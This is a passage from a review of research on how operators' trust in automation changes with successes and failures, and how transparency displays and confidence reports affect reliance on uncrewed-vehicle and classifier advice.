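People's trust tends to rise slightly after a success and fall by more after a failure. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked properly and dropped sharply the two times it failed.

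Yang and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds when failures are common. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then showed them 40 pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. For each pair, participants gave an answer, received advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and then gave a final answer. After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

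| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures moved trust about three times as far as successes, but this alone doesn't show that people are biased. In the Beta model, if the current estimate is p and n is a + b + s + f, a success raises the estimate by (1 − p) / (n + 1) and a failure lowers it by p / (n + 1). A failure therefore moves the estimate p / (1 − p) times as far as a success. That ratio is 2.3 when p is 0.7, 4 when it is 0.8 and 9 when it is 0.9, because a failure is more surprising in a machine that rarely fails. An unbiased observer could therefore show a ratio of three. The model also implies that the ratio should grow with the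 aid's reliability. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, although with three groups drawn from 75 people they could have missed one.

The bottom half of the table shows a clearer departure. When participants had first answered correctly and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 points if they kept their answer and by 5.0 if they switched to the aid's wrong answer. The aid's mistake was equally good evidence about its reliability in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, meaning that people partly forgive failures that do no harm. Such failures can still reduce trust. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes process-control experiments in which temporary errors reduced trust even though they didn't affect the system's long-term operation. At sea, an operator may learn less from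 a wrong label that has no consequences than from one that sends a boarding party to the wrong boat, even though both are equally informative.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built unequal reactions into the Beta model by giving each success a weight wₛ and each failure a weight w_f. With a machine of constant reliability r, trust eventually settles at:

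long-run trust = r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)

If successes and failures carry equal weight, trust settles at r, the machine's reliability. If a failure counts twice as much as a success, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82, and further experience doesn't raise it to 0.9.

The model was fitted to ratings from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. For most people, the failure weight was larger than the success weight. Using each person's first ten ratings and one more every ten trials, the model predicted trust with an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. A trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, so the fitted weights show how the ratings changed but are not enough to establish undertrust.

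Unequal weights can also hide the effect of biased evidence. Suppose an operator counts each failure double but notices only half of them. Trust in the 90% classifier settles at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.905, close to the correct 0.90. A display that revealed every failure would lower trust to 0.82, even though the classifier had not changed. Better observability could therefore worsen this operator's calibration unless training also corrected the weighting.

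Early failures have the largest immediate effect. In the Beta model, a failure on the first trial lowers a neutral operator's estimate from 0.50 to 0.33, while one that follows 90 successes and 9 failures lowers it by less than 0.01. Most of the drone operators' ratings also fluctuated at first and then settled. But the order of events doesn't affect the model's final estimate, so the model can't explain why a bad first day might have a lasting effect on trust.

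Trust takes longer to recover than to lose, which is a problem only if the machine's performance has actually recovered. At the average rates in the picture experiment, about three routine successes would make up for one failure that the person had caught. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) also cites research in which trust recovered slowly from severe failures.

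### Differences between people

These averages conceal large differences between participants. Guo and Yang sorted them into three types: Bayesian decision makers, whose ratings followed the model; oscillators, whose ratings swung widely; and disbelievers, whose ratings stayed very low. The model predicted the first group well, but they were not necessarily applying Bayes' rule. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) found the same types in a different task, where the disbelievers expected less of automation than the others did.

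In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) looked for the same three types among people using a less reliable system. Their 130 participants used a joystick to steer a drifting circle towards a target while searching drone photographs for a threat. They received "Danger" or "Clear" alerts, which they could either follow or switch screens to check for themselves. The alerts were right 62% to 70% of the time. The three types appeared again, and disbelievers were the least likely to follow an alert without checking. They also tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less of the technology.

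A decision tree based on seven personal characteristics assigned people to the right type 70% of the time, which is too inaccurate for choosing operators. How much better this is than guessing depends on how common the types are. If 60% of people belonged to one type, guessing that type for everyone would be right 60% of the time.

The label "disbeliever" may also be unfair to some operators, since a low overall rating may have been a reasonable response to the many false alarms in the 62% condition. Only 10 of the 100 sites in that condition held a threat, and the detector gave 44 "Danger" alerts, of which 8 were correct. "Danger" was therefore right 18% of the time and "Clear" 96% of the time, compared with 67% and 75% in the 70% condition.

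Not everyone reacts more strongly to failure than to success. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants adjusted the formation's width and reported changes in their trust while also doing subtraction problems. A wide formation searched faster but was more likely to miss someone. The researchers then fitted a model in which trust could respond differently depending on whether the robots were doing better or worse than before. About 59% of people responded in much the same way to both, 33% were quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8%, or about four people, showed the opposite pattern.

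Some models fitted to one person's first session predicted that person's second session badly. For the two smaller groups, a model fitted to the whole group had a lower worst error than the individual models did. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people responding differently from one session to the next. An operator's trust profile from one exercise may therefore be out of date by the next.

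### How trust affects what operators see

In the work described so far, operators receive evidence about the machine regardless of what they do. Chung and Yang told participants the truth about every site, including sites they had not looked at, and Guo and Yang assume in their model that the operator learns the result immediately. On a patrol, the operator's evidence depends partly on how closely the operator watches, and an operator who trusts the machine has less reason to watch. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes a general version of this cycle. Signals from an unmanned ground vehicle affect its operator's trust, which affects the operator's commands, which in turn affect what the vehicle does and reports next.

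In the Beta model, this loop could raise trust far above a classifier's actual reliability. An operator might start from a = b = 1 and check a share of contacts equal to one minus the expected reliability, so that an expected reliability of 0.9 means checking 10% of contacts. The operator counts every unchecked contact as a success because they saw no error. After 100 contacts, the average estimate would be 98.5% for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, and 96.6% for one that is right 70% of the time. Both estimates would keep rising towards 100%. Even though this operator judges every checked contact correctly, they end up with far too much trust and almost no resolution.

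This example is also simplified, and real operators don't follow so neat a rule. The harmful step in it is counting unchecked contacts as successes. If the operator counted only checked contacts, and chose which ones to check at random, the estimate would form slowly but would not be biased.

Distrust also affects how much an operator learns about the classifier. A doubtful operator who checks every label collects plenty of evidence and can discover that the classifier is better than it seemed, but one who switches it off learns nothing more about it. A failure on the first day could therefore have a lasting effect if it leads the operator to switch the classifier off, even though the order of events makes no difference in the Beta model.

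The evidence for the loop is uneven. Operators who trust automation more do tend to monitor and intervene less. The disbelievers followed fewer alerts blindly, and in a simulation that Clare analysed, operators who were more satisfied with an automated scheduler gave the vehicles fewer new search tasks (a correlation of −0.394). But satisfaction is only a stand-in for trust, and a careful person might both doubt more and check more. It is harder to say whether reduced monitoring then raises trust, and this can't be tested in an experiment where all participants are told the results.

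### Modelling one operator with several vehicles

Clare built such loops into a system-dynamics model, which represents quantities that build up or decline over time and the delays between them. The model simulates one operator who guides a team of unmanned vehicles with the help of an automated scheduler. The vehicles can search on their own, but the operator can add search tasks and ask for a new plan.

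In the model, the operator perceives the vehicles' rate of progress after a delay and compares it with the rate they expected:

performance gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) / expected rate

If the operator expects the vehicles to search four squares of the map per second and perceives three, the gap is 25%. Trust then falls gradually, and the operator intervenes more often. These interventions change the vehicles' performance, which affects the next comparison between what the operator expects and perceives. In a second loop, the operator's expectations move towards what they perceive, and in a third, interventions become less effective when the workload is too high.

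Because operators also adjust their expectations, their trust can recover without any improvement in performance. If the vehicles keep searching three squares per second, the operator eventually comes to expect three, which closes the gap between expected and observed performance. A plain count of successes and failures would keep the trust estimate low as long as performance stayed poor.

In the search missions that Clare used to build the model, an operator who accepted every plan and added nothing covered 56.2% of the area. The average operator covered 61.7% and the best group 76.6%. The best group intervened more and was less satisfied with the scheduler's plans. Their dissatisfaction was justified, because earlier studies had shown that the scheduler's search was not optimal. With a better scheduler, or one that needs time to settle after each change, the same interventions could do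 harm.

*Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* describes an experiment in which researchers primed three groups of operators to start with different levels of trust in the scheduler. People who often played video games tended to overtrust it, and gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than gamers primed to trust it more. In the Beta model's terms, the priming changed a and b. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, report that the model predicted performance in urban search and rescue tasks to within 2.3%.

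Accurate predictions of performance don't prove that the model represents trust correctly, since errors in two of its parts could cancel out. The model also can't represent failures that look like successes, because its operator sees the vehicles' true rate of progress, though after a delay. Clare designed it for moderate to heavy workloads and left long, quiet watches to later research.

### Displays that adapt to estimated trust

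If software could estimate an operator's trust during a mission, it could change what the operator sees. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built such a system using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when the relevant conditions are hidden and must be inferred. The system estimates whether the person's trust and workload are each low or high, based on whether they follow a recommendation and how long they take to respond. It then chooses how much information to display.

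The researchers fitted the model to data from 196 people who searched simulated buildings online. Before each building, a robot that was right 70% of the time recommended light or heavy armour. Light armour took 3 seconds, plus another 20 if gunmen were inside, as they were in half the buildings. Heavy armour always took 7 seconds. The display showed the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a gauge of the danger the robot had detected, or both of these with seven thermal images.

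The inference works like this. The fitted model gives a new participant an 87% chance of high trust. A person with low trust rejects a recommendation 99.7% of the time, and a person with high trust does so 2.1% of the time. If the participant rejects the first recommendation, and trust has not changed in the meantime, the chance that it is low rises from 13% to:

(0.129 × 0.997) / (0.129 × 0.997 + 0.871 × 0.021) ≈ 87%

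Such a large jump from a single choice shows that "trust" in this model means little more than compliance. An operator who rejects a recommendation because the thermal images clearly contradict it would count as distrustful. The problem is worse in the armour task, where there is still a 30% chance of gunmen when the robot recommends light armour. The average time with light armour is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for heavy armour. An operator who saw only the recommendation would do best to reject light armour every time, but the model would label this as low trust.

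Akash and colleagues designed the software to minimise the time lost through wrong decisions and slow responses, rather than to produce high trust, so it can favour disagreement when the robot is probably wrong. In the fitted model, the fullest display was usually the most likely to move a person from high trust to low and to keep workload high, so more information helped at some moments but was a burden at others. The researchers tested three adaptive policies against a fixed display and concluded that changing the display in response to estimated trust and workload can optimise the team's performance.

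This would be harder to use on a patrol vessel. The calculation requires the robot's accuracy and the proportion of buildings with gunmen, both of which the experimenters set. At sea, the classifier's accuracy drops in clutter, and nobody knows in advance what proportion of contacts are hostile. If the software still assumed the open-water accuracy, it would count an operator's sensible increase in rejections as a loss of trust and might select a display to reverse it.

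### Repairing and managing trust

Designers have also tried to restore trust after a failure by having machines apologise, explain themselves, deny fault or promise to do better. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, report that the findings are mixed and that no method has proved superior. Apologies work better soon after the failure, and explanations work less well after a severe one.

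Whether trust should recover after a failure depends on whether the cause remains. If salt on the camera lens caused a wrong label and the crew has since cleaned the lens, the failure is weaker evidence about the next classification, and the operator should give it less weight. An explanation that establishes that the cause is gone improves calibration. An apology contains no information about the classifier's reliability, so if it raises trust while the fault remains, it creates overtrust. Experiments on trust repair should therefore record the machine's later performance as well as the operator's trust.

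Webb and Hunt think trust repair is too narrow an aim. They propose "trust satisficing", or keeping trust good enough for the task. Before a mission, the team would measure trust in the robots, explain how they make decisions and agree when humans should take more control. During the mission, software would estimate trust from signs such as how often people override a robot, and compare the estimate with the trust the task requires. If trust was too low, the team could raise it, or give people more control so that the task required less trust. If trust was too high for the robot's abilities, warnings about the robot's limits could lower it. Afterwards, the team would review the records and simulate what other choices might have achieved.

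The Beta model offers some support for the idea that trust can be good enough without being precise. Suppose an operator would classify 60% of contacts correctly without help. After 18 successes and 2 failures, the range for the classifier's reliability is still wide, from 0.70 to 0.97, but all of it is above 0.60, so an operator who cannot check the classifier's answer already knows enough to accept it. Greater precision would matter only if the range included 0.60.

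However, trust that is sufficient for a task can still be misplaced. The classifier may have got worse since those 20 outcomes. Webb and Hunt allow for this with warnings, but these depend on someone noticing that the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, which estimates of the operator's trust don't show. They also treat more overrides and closer monitoring as signs of falling trust that could prompt a robot to try to repair it. But an operator who overrides the classifier more often in clutter may have understood the situation correctly, and the robot's attempt to restore trust would then undermine good judgement.

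The measures are also at an early stage, as Webb and Hunt acknowledge. In their experiment with 22 participants, each working with two robots, changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. The researchers deliberately interrupted communications during the task, and one participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." The measure might help a firefighter's team, but probably not an operator ashore, who does not move around with the vessel.

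Giving people more control is the most practical part of the proposal because it can work without an estimate of trust. One way would be a standing order to confirm every classification in clutter, if the operator has time.

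## What displays of the machine's state and reasoning do to trust

An operator ashore learns about an uncrewed vessel mainly from a display. Designers can have it show the vessel's fuel level, its reasons for labelling a contact a fishing boat, or the chance that the label is wrong. Showing such information has helped people reject bad advice in some experiments, but in others it has led them to accept more bad advice or given them more to read without improving their decisions.

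### The three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model behind several of the military experiments. It defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The model has three levels, adapted from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people first perceive the elements of a situation, then understand what they mean together, and then project what will happen next.

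Suppose the patrol vessel has labelled a contact a fishing boat and proposes to continue its patrol. The table shows what each level might display and what mistake that display might expose.

| Level | What the display would show | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Status and intent | Position, fuel and sensor health; the goal, "patrol the northern sector"; the label, "fishing boat"; the proposed action, "continue patrol" | The vessel is patrolling the wrong sector |
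| 2. Reasoning | The label rests on a slow speed, a looping track and a small radar return; salt has blocked the camera; fuel allows a detour of up to 20 minutes | A smuggler waiting for a delivery would produce the same track, and no image rules that out |
| 3. Predictions and uncertainty | The label has a 70% chance of being right; the contact will leave sensor range in 12 minutes | The patrol would lose the contact before anyone could check a doubtful label |

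Endsley's levels build on each other, but an operator may not need all three levels of transparency. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time could make a good decision from the proposed action and its likely outcome, without seeing the reasoning. For example, an operator who sees "continue patrol", "70%" and "12 minutes" knows that any check must start soon.

Level 2 can also show what information the machine is missing. Chen and colleagues give the example of a ground vehicle that accompanies an infantry squad and must find cover from enemy fire before it crosses an area. If the vehicle doesn't have enough information to find cover, it should notify the operator.

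If a display reveals that a machine is unreliable, trust should fall, so the model does not predict that transparency will raise trust in general. Chen and colleagues expect a good display to make operators more likely to accept the machine's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. An experiment to test this needs a machine that is sometimes wrong and a record of which advice operators accepted. Chen and colleagues also expect more information to increase workload because operators have more to read, although a display can offset this by doing some of the operators' calculations.

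### Rejecting bad advice

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two such experiments with RoboLeader, software that manages a team of robots for a human supervisor. Each had 60 participants, students and local residents averaging about 21 years old. They supervised a simulated convoy of their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as dense fog or an enemy threat, RoboLeader recommended a detour.

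Each participant received 18 recommendations over three missions, 12 right and 6 wrong. They could catch the wrong ones because their commander sent a message when a hazard on the original route had cleared. Meanwhile, they had to look for hostile people in the vehicles' camera feeds and answer questions from command.

Wright and colleagues divided the participants in each experiment into three groups of 20. One group saw only RoboLeader's recommendation, another also saw the reason for it, and the third saw both and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the original route only. In the second, it also showed hazards on the detour, and RoboLeader's reasons included how it had weighed each hazard.

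| Experiment and message | Wrong advice accepted (of 6) | Right advice rejected (of 12) | Trust score (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| First: with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
| First: with reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |
| Second: recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 51.0 |
| Second: with reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 51.8 |
| Second: with reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 52.0 |

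In the first experiment, people accepted 19% of the wrong advice when it came with reasons, compared with 54% when it didn't. Reasons did not significantly change how often people rejected right advice. As the model predicts, people became more selective rather than more suspicious of all advice.

Showing the age of the information undid most of that gain, and people who saw it accepted 44% of the wrong advice. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail made the advice ambiguous. Someone who knows that a report of fog is six hours old still can't tell from that alone whether it's true. But individual results varied widely. Of the twelve people in the first experiment who judged all 18 recommendations correctly, half were in the group that saw the age, so it seems to have helped some people and misled others.

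The group that saw only the reason made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest trust scores. Its average was significantly lower than that of the group that also saw the age, but not significantly lower than that of the group that saw no reasons. A designer who relied on trust scores would have chosen the display with the reason and age, even though its users accepted more than twice as much bad advice as people who saw the reason alone.

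The second experiment shows why researchers should measure acceptance of good and bad advice separately. People who saw only recommendations accepted 17% of the wrong ones, compared with 54% in the first experiment, but they also rejected 31% of the right ones, compared with 7% before. Their average score was 13.2 out of 18, slightly below the earlier 14.1.

The sensitivity measure d′, which combines the two acceptance rates, shows the same pattern. Calculated from the group averages, d′ without reasons was about 1.4 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. It was 2.2 for the group in the first experiment that saw reasons alone. Hazards on the detour apparently made people warier of RoboLeader without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. The comparison between experiments is weaker than those within each one, because different people took part in the two. Within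 the second experiment, reasons made no significant difference to either kind of error.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) found that transparency helped operators choose between plans for several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, software recommended a first and a second choice. The first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Every participant used displays at three levels of transparency. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

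In both tasks, the operator could learn something that the machine had not taken into account. If the machine displays the reason for its recommendation, the operator knows which fact to check. For example, if RoboLeader recommends a detour because of fog, and the commander has just reported that the fog has lifted, the operator can easily see the mistake. Without the reason, the operator must first work out which hazard led to the recommendation.

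*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), an Australian study of decisions about uncrewed vehicles, compared fixed low and high transparency with a display that let operators choose the level. Greater transparency helped people use the automation more accurately, but letting them choose the level brought no further gain over a fixed setting.

In an earlier Australian experiment, people agreed or disagreed with automated advice about which vehicle to send on each mission. Higher transparency made their decisions faster and more accurate, reduced their workload and increased their trust. A likely explanation is that the display showed people information they would otherwise have had to work out themselves. For instance, an operator who can see how long each vehicle would take doesn't have to estimate the times from a map.

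### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with experience in artificial intelligence or machine learning to review alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The participants reviewed the alerts after the event instead of during a flight. Each person judged the same 20 alerts. The detection software was right about 14 of them and wrong about 6.

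One group saw only the software's verdict. Another had a dashboard with charts showing which data had led to the verdict and what changes would have reversed it. The third could ask a language model questions in ordinary language, and it answered using the same kinds of evidence. The researchers recorded decisions before and after people used the interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
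|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to the software's right one | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Made the right final decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more likely to accept good advice, but also more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. Overall accuracy still rose, apparently mostly because people agreed more often with software that was more accurate than they were. Someone who accepted all 20 of the software's verdicts would have scored 70%, only slightly below the two groups with explanations. With less accurate software or more expert reviewers, the same change in behaviour could have lowered the score.

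The conversational group kept the fewest correct answers, but its average trust rating was almost the same as the dashboard group's (4.23 and 4.20). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the data into a coherent story and made uncertainty harder to notice. They recommend steps that make people stop and examine the evidence before deciding.

The difference between the dashboard and the conversation is less certain than the difference between having explanations and having none. With about 19 people in each group and widely varying results, a gap between 29% and 11% could arise by chance. The reported test statistic for this measure is H = 38, but the group averages and spreads for 57 people imply a value nearer 10. Even 10 would be strong evidence that the three groups differed in some way.

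An explanation helps an operator detect errors only if it tends to look different when the machine is wrong. Suppose the patrol vessel's classifier is right about 70% of contacts in clutter, and its explanations look convincing for 90% of right labels and 90% of wrong ones. After a convincing explanation, the chance that the label is right is:

(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 70%

The operator has learned nothing about whether the label is right. If the explanations looked convincing for 90% of right labels but only 30% of wrong ones, the chance would be:

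(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 87.5%

After an unconvincing explanation, the label would have only a 25% chance of being correct. With only two possible labels, an operator who accepted labels with convincing explanations and rejected the rest would be right 84% of the time. With the first kind of explanation, an operator following the same rule would be right 66% of the time, which is worse than accepting every label.

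An explanation can describe the software's reasoning accurately and still fail this test. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether the dashboard's most important features drove each verdict by replacing them with other values from the training data and measuring how far the software's probability for its original answer fell. A large fall shows that the features influenced the verdict, but not that they were good evidence for it. If the classifier calls every slow boat with a looping track a fishing boat, an accurate explanation will give the same reason for a smuggler's boat as for a fisherman's.

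This may be why reasons worked better in the first RoboLeader experiment. The convoy supervisors could compare a reason with separate reports from their commander. The explanations shown to people reviewing drone alerts came from the same data as the verdict, so the reviewers needed their own knowledge of attacks to spot an error. But the two tasks differed in many other ways, and no experiment here varied only whether the operator had independent information.

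### Stated trust and workload

Transparency has had no consistent effect on how much people say they trust a machine. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), an early test of the model, had 45 college students monitor a simulated ground vehicle moving with a squad of soldiers and answer questions about the vehicle's condition and the hazards around it.

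Boyce and colleagues put 15 students in each of three groups:

- The first saw coloured icons for the current state of the vehicle's perception, battery, mechanical parts and communications.
- The second also saw red and green areas on the map, which marked dangers such as shelling or jamming and helpful conditions such as smooth terrain.
- The third also saw which of these areas were uncertain, and icons that predicted the vehicle's condition at the end of the route.

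The students completed a modified version of the Jian trust questionnaire before and after the task. Average scores fell from 54.6 to 52.7 in the first group, rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the second, and fell from 61.5 to 60.1 in the third. The difference between these changes was barely significant (p = 0.045), and follow-up comparisons between individual groups found no significant differences. A second trust questionnaire did not show the same pattern, and workload did not differ significantly.

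Boyce and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample makes the results better suited to a pilot study. The students only watched, so the experiment didn't measure whether they would accept good advice or reject bad advice. It also doesn't show whether the second group's higher trust was justified.

In their comments on the display, 11 of the 15 students in the second group named the coloured areas as something they had used or found useful. Only 3 students in the third group did so, while 12 named the basic status icons and none named the predictions or the uncertainty markings. The third group seems not to have used this extra information, which may also have drawn their attention away from the coloured areas.

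Later Army work, described in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), found in two experiments that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display added uncertainty. Uncertainty can be a good reason for caution, so this is not a failure of the display. In related work on an interface for managing several vehicles, people found the system less usable when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better.

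The strongest evidence that transparency can add to workload comes from trained aviators. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on four simultaneous computer tasks. Software estimated their workload and could take over part of the work. In half the sessions, the display showed the automation's state and its reasons for acting. The researchers also varied whether the aviators chose when to hand over a task or the software took it from them. Each aviator tried all four combinations.

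Transparent displays increased the aviators' workload (p = 0.002), although Vogl and colleagues had expected them to reduce it, and made it harder to monitor the system and manage several tasks. The aviators understood the situation and predicted what would happen next better with the displays that hid the automation's reasoning. Transparency did not significantly change trust (p = 0.098). Trust depended more on the handover method and was higher when the aviators could choose (p = 0.002).

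The best combination was a voluntary handover with the simpler display, and the worst was a forced handover with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler display by default, with explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a mission. This could limit the added workload. But Tatasciore and colleagues found that letting people choose the transparency level did not make them more accurate, so designers should not assume that operators will ask for an explanation when they most need one.

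These results are consistent with the experiments in which transparency left workload unchanged or reduced it. In the uncrewed-vehicle tasks, the information helped with a decision the operator had to make anyway. The aviators' display explained when and why the automation took over, which gave them more to read while they worked on other tasks. The aviators didn't have to sort right advice from wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the display would have exposed enough errors to justify the extra workload.

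A workload questionnaire can also miss some of the attention a display takes up. In the second RoboLeader experiment, ratings of overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw reasons and ages spotted about 40 hostile targets on average, compared with about 48 for people who saw reasons alone. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). If the difference is real, RoboLeader's messages took some of people's attention away from the search for threats.

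Designers can reduce this burden by making information quicker to take in. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell for a map that shows several uncrewed vehicles. Larger icons mark the vehicles that can reach a target sooner, and solid icons mark those with the right equipment. An operator can see at a glance why the software chose a distant vehicle over a closer one that lacked the right sensor.

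A display can condense information too far. De Visser and others designed a single icon that shows five kinds of evidence about risk and trust through its panels, colours and positions. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator would have to memorise many combinations, and that two icons with different meanings might look almost the same. Misreading such an icon could leave an operator worse off than having no icon.

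### How consistent the results are

The table compares more transparency with less in each experiment. "No clear change" means the researchers found no statistically reliable difference, though a study with small groups can miss a real one. Both RoboLeader rows compare showing reasons alone with showing no reasons.

| Experiment | Stated trust | Accepting good advice | Rejecting bad advice | Workload |
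|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyce and colleagues, ground vehicle | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured | No clear change |
| Wright and colleagues, first convoy experiment | No clear change | No clear change | Much better | No clear change |
| Wright and colleagues, second convoy experiment | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mercado and colleagues, choice of plans | Higher | Better choices overall | Better choices overall | No clear change |
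| Vogl and colleagues, aviators | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured | Higher |
| Nguyen and colleagues, drone alerts | Similar for both interfaces | Better | Much worse | Not measured |

Experiments disagree most about whether explanations help people reject bad advice, the ability that matters most for preventing overtrust. Explanations reduced the acceptance of bad advice by almost two-thirds in one experiment but cut people's resistance to it by half or more in another. An average of the two results would describe neither experiment well. Before expecting a benefit on a new task, a designer would need to know whether operators can check the explanation against something else.

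In experiments on wilderness search and rescue, adding detail made the system seem more transparent up to a point, and then less transparent. In another experiment, people trusted a reliable aid more than an unreliable one, but the amount of explanation did not affect their trust or how often they handed work to the aid. Their main task was demanding, so they may not have had time to read beyond the recommendation.

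Differences in terms and methods make it hard to combine the results. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed studies from 2012 to June 2022 and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. They also note that people confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. The meaning of "transparency" also varies. Boyce and colleagues used it for map areas, Wright and colleagues for a sentence of reasoning, and Vogl and colleagues for the state of an automated assistant. A review that counted all three as "more transparency" would be grouping different treatments together.

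Most participants were also students or other people without military experience. The aviators were the exception, and transparency had its worst results with them in several respects. Experts may need less explanation because they already know what the automation is likely to do. But the aviators' task was also unusual, so the results can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the task. A useful next experiment would give trained operators and novices the same uncrewed-vehicle task, with the same mixture of good and bad advice.

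### Reports of the machine's own confidence

Many classifiers can report how confident they are in each answer, which is level 3 information in the transparency model. These reports are well calibrated if, for example, labels with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Well-calibrated reports could help the operator decide whether to believe the machine in a particular case, a problem that overall accuracy figures leave unsolved.

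Suppose the patrol vessel's classifier labels 200 contacts and gets 50 wrong. It marks 100 labels as high confidence and the other 100 as low confidence. The operator has time to check 100 contacts, chooses the low-confidence ones, and correctly identifies each one.

| Confidence reports | High and low figures reported | Labels actually right | Errors caught (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 90% and 60% | 90% and 60% | 40 |
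| Too high, but in the right order | 98% and 85% | 90% and 60% | 40 |
| Unrelated to accuracy | 90% and 60% | 75% and 75% | 25 |
| In the wrong order | 90% and 60% | 60% and 90% | 10 |

If the machine's confidence reports are too high but in the right order, the operator can still use them to pick the right contacts to check, but may decide that checks are unnecessary. An operator who took the figures at face value would expect 17 errors among the 200 labels, when there are really 50. Training or a simple correction to the figures could fix this if testers know how far off the figures are.

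The last two cases are harder to correct. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, checking the low-confidence labels catches no more errors than checking at random. If confidence is higher where accuracy is lower, an operator who checks the low-confidence labels misses most of the errors and would do better checking at random. In both cases, the operator would also trust the high-confidence labels too much.

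Nguyen and colleagues deliberately broke the link between confidence and accuracy by including alerts on which the software was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. This stopped people from relying on the confidence figure alone and made them use the explanations. But every group saw the same alerts, so the experiment can't show how much the misleading confidence figures contributed to people's errors, or how people would have used the same interfaces with reliable figures.

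Even ordinary confidence reports do not always help. In the earlier Australian experiment on choosing vehicles, some participants also saw whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. These reports brought no overall improvement, although greater transparency about the reasoning did. A two-step scale carries little information, and people who can already see why a recommendation might be wrong may gain little from it.

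Information about a machine's general reliability has had somewhat better results. The review by Mehrotra and colleagues describes a 2008 experiment with an aid for combat identification, or telling friend from enemy. People who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. This result alone does not establish better calibration, because greater reliance is an improvement only if the aid is reliable enough to justify it. The review also cites a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

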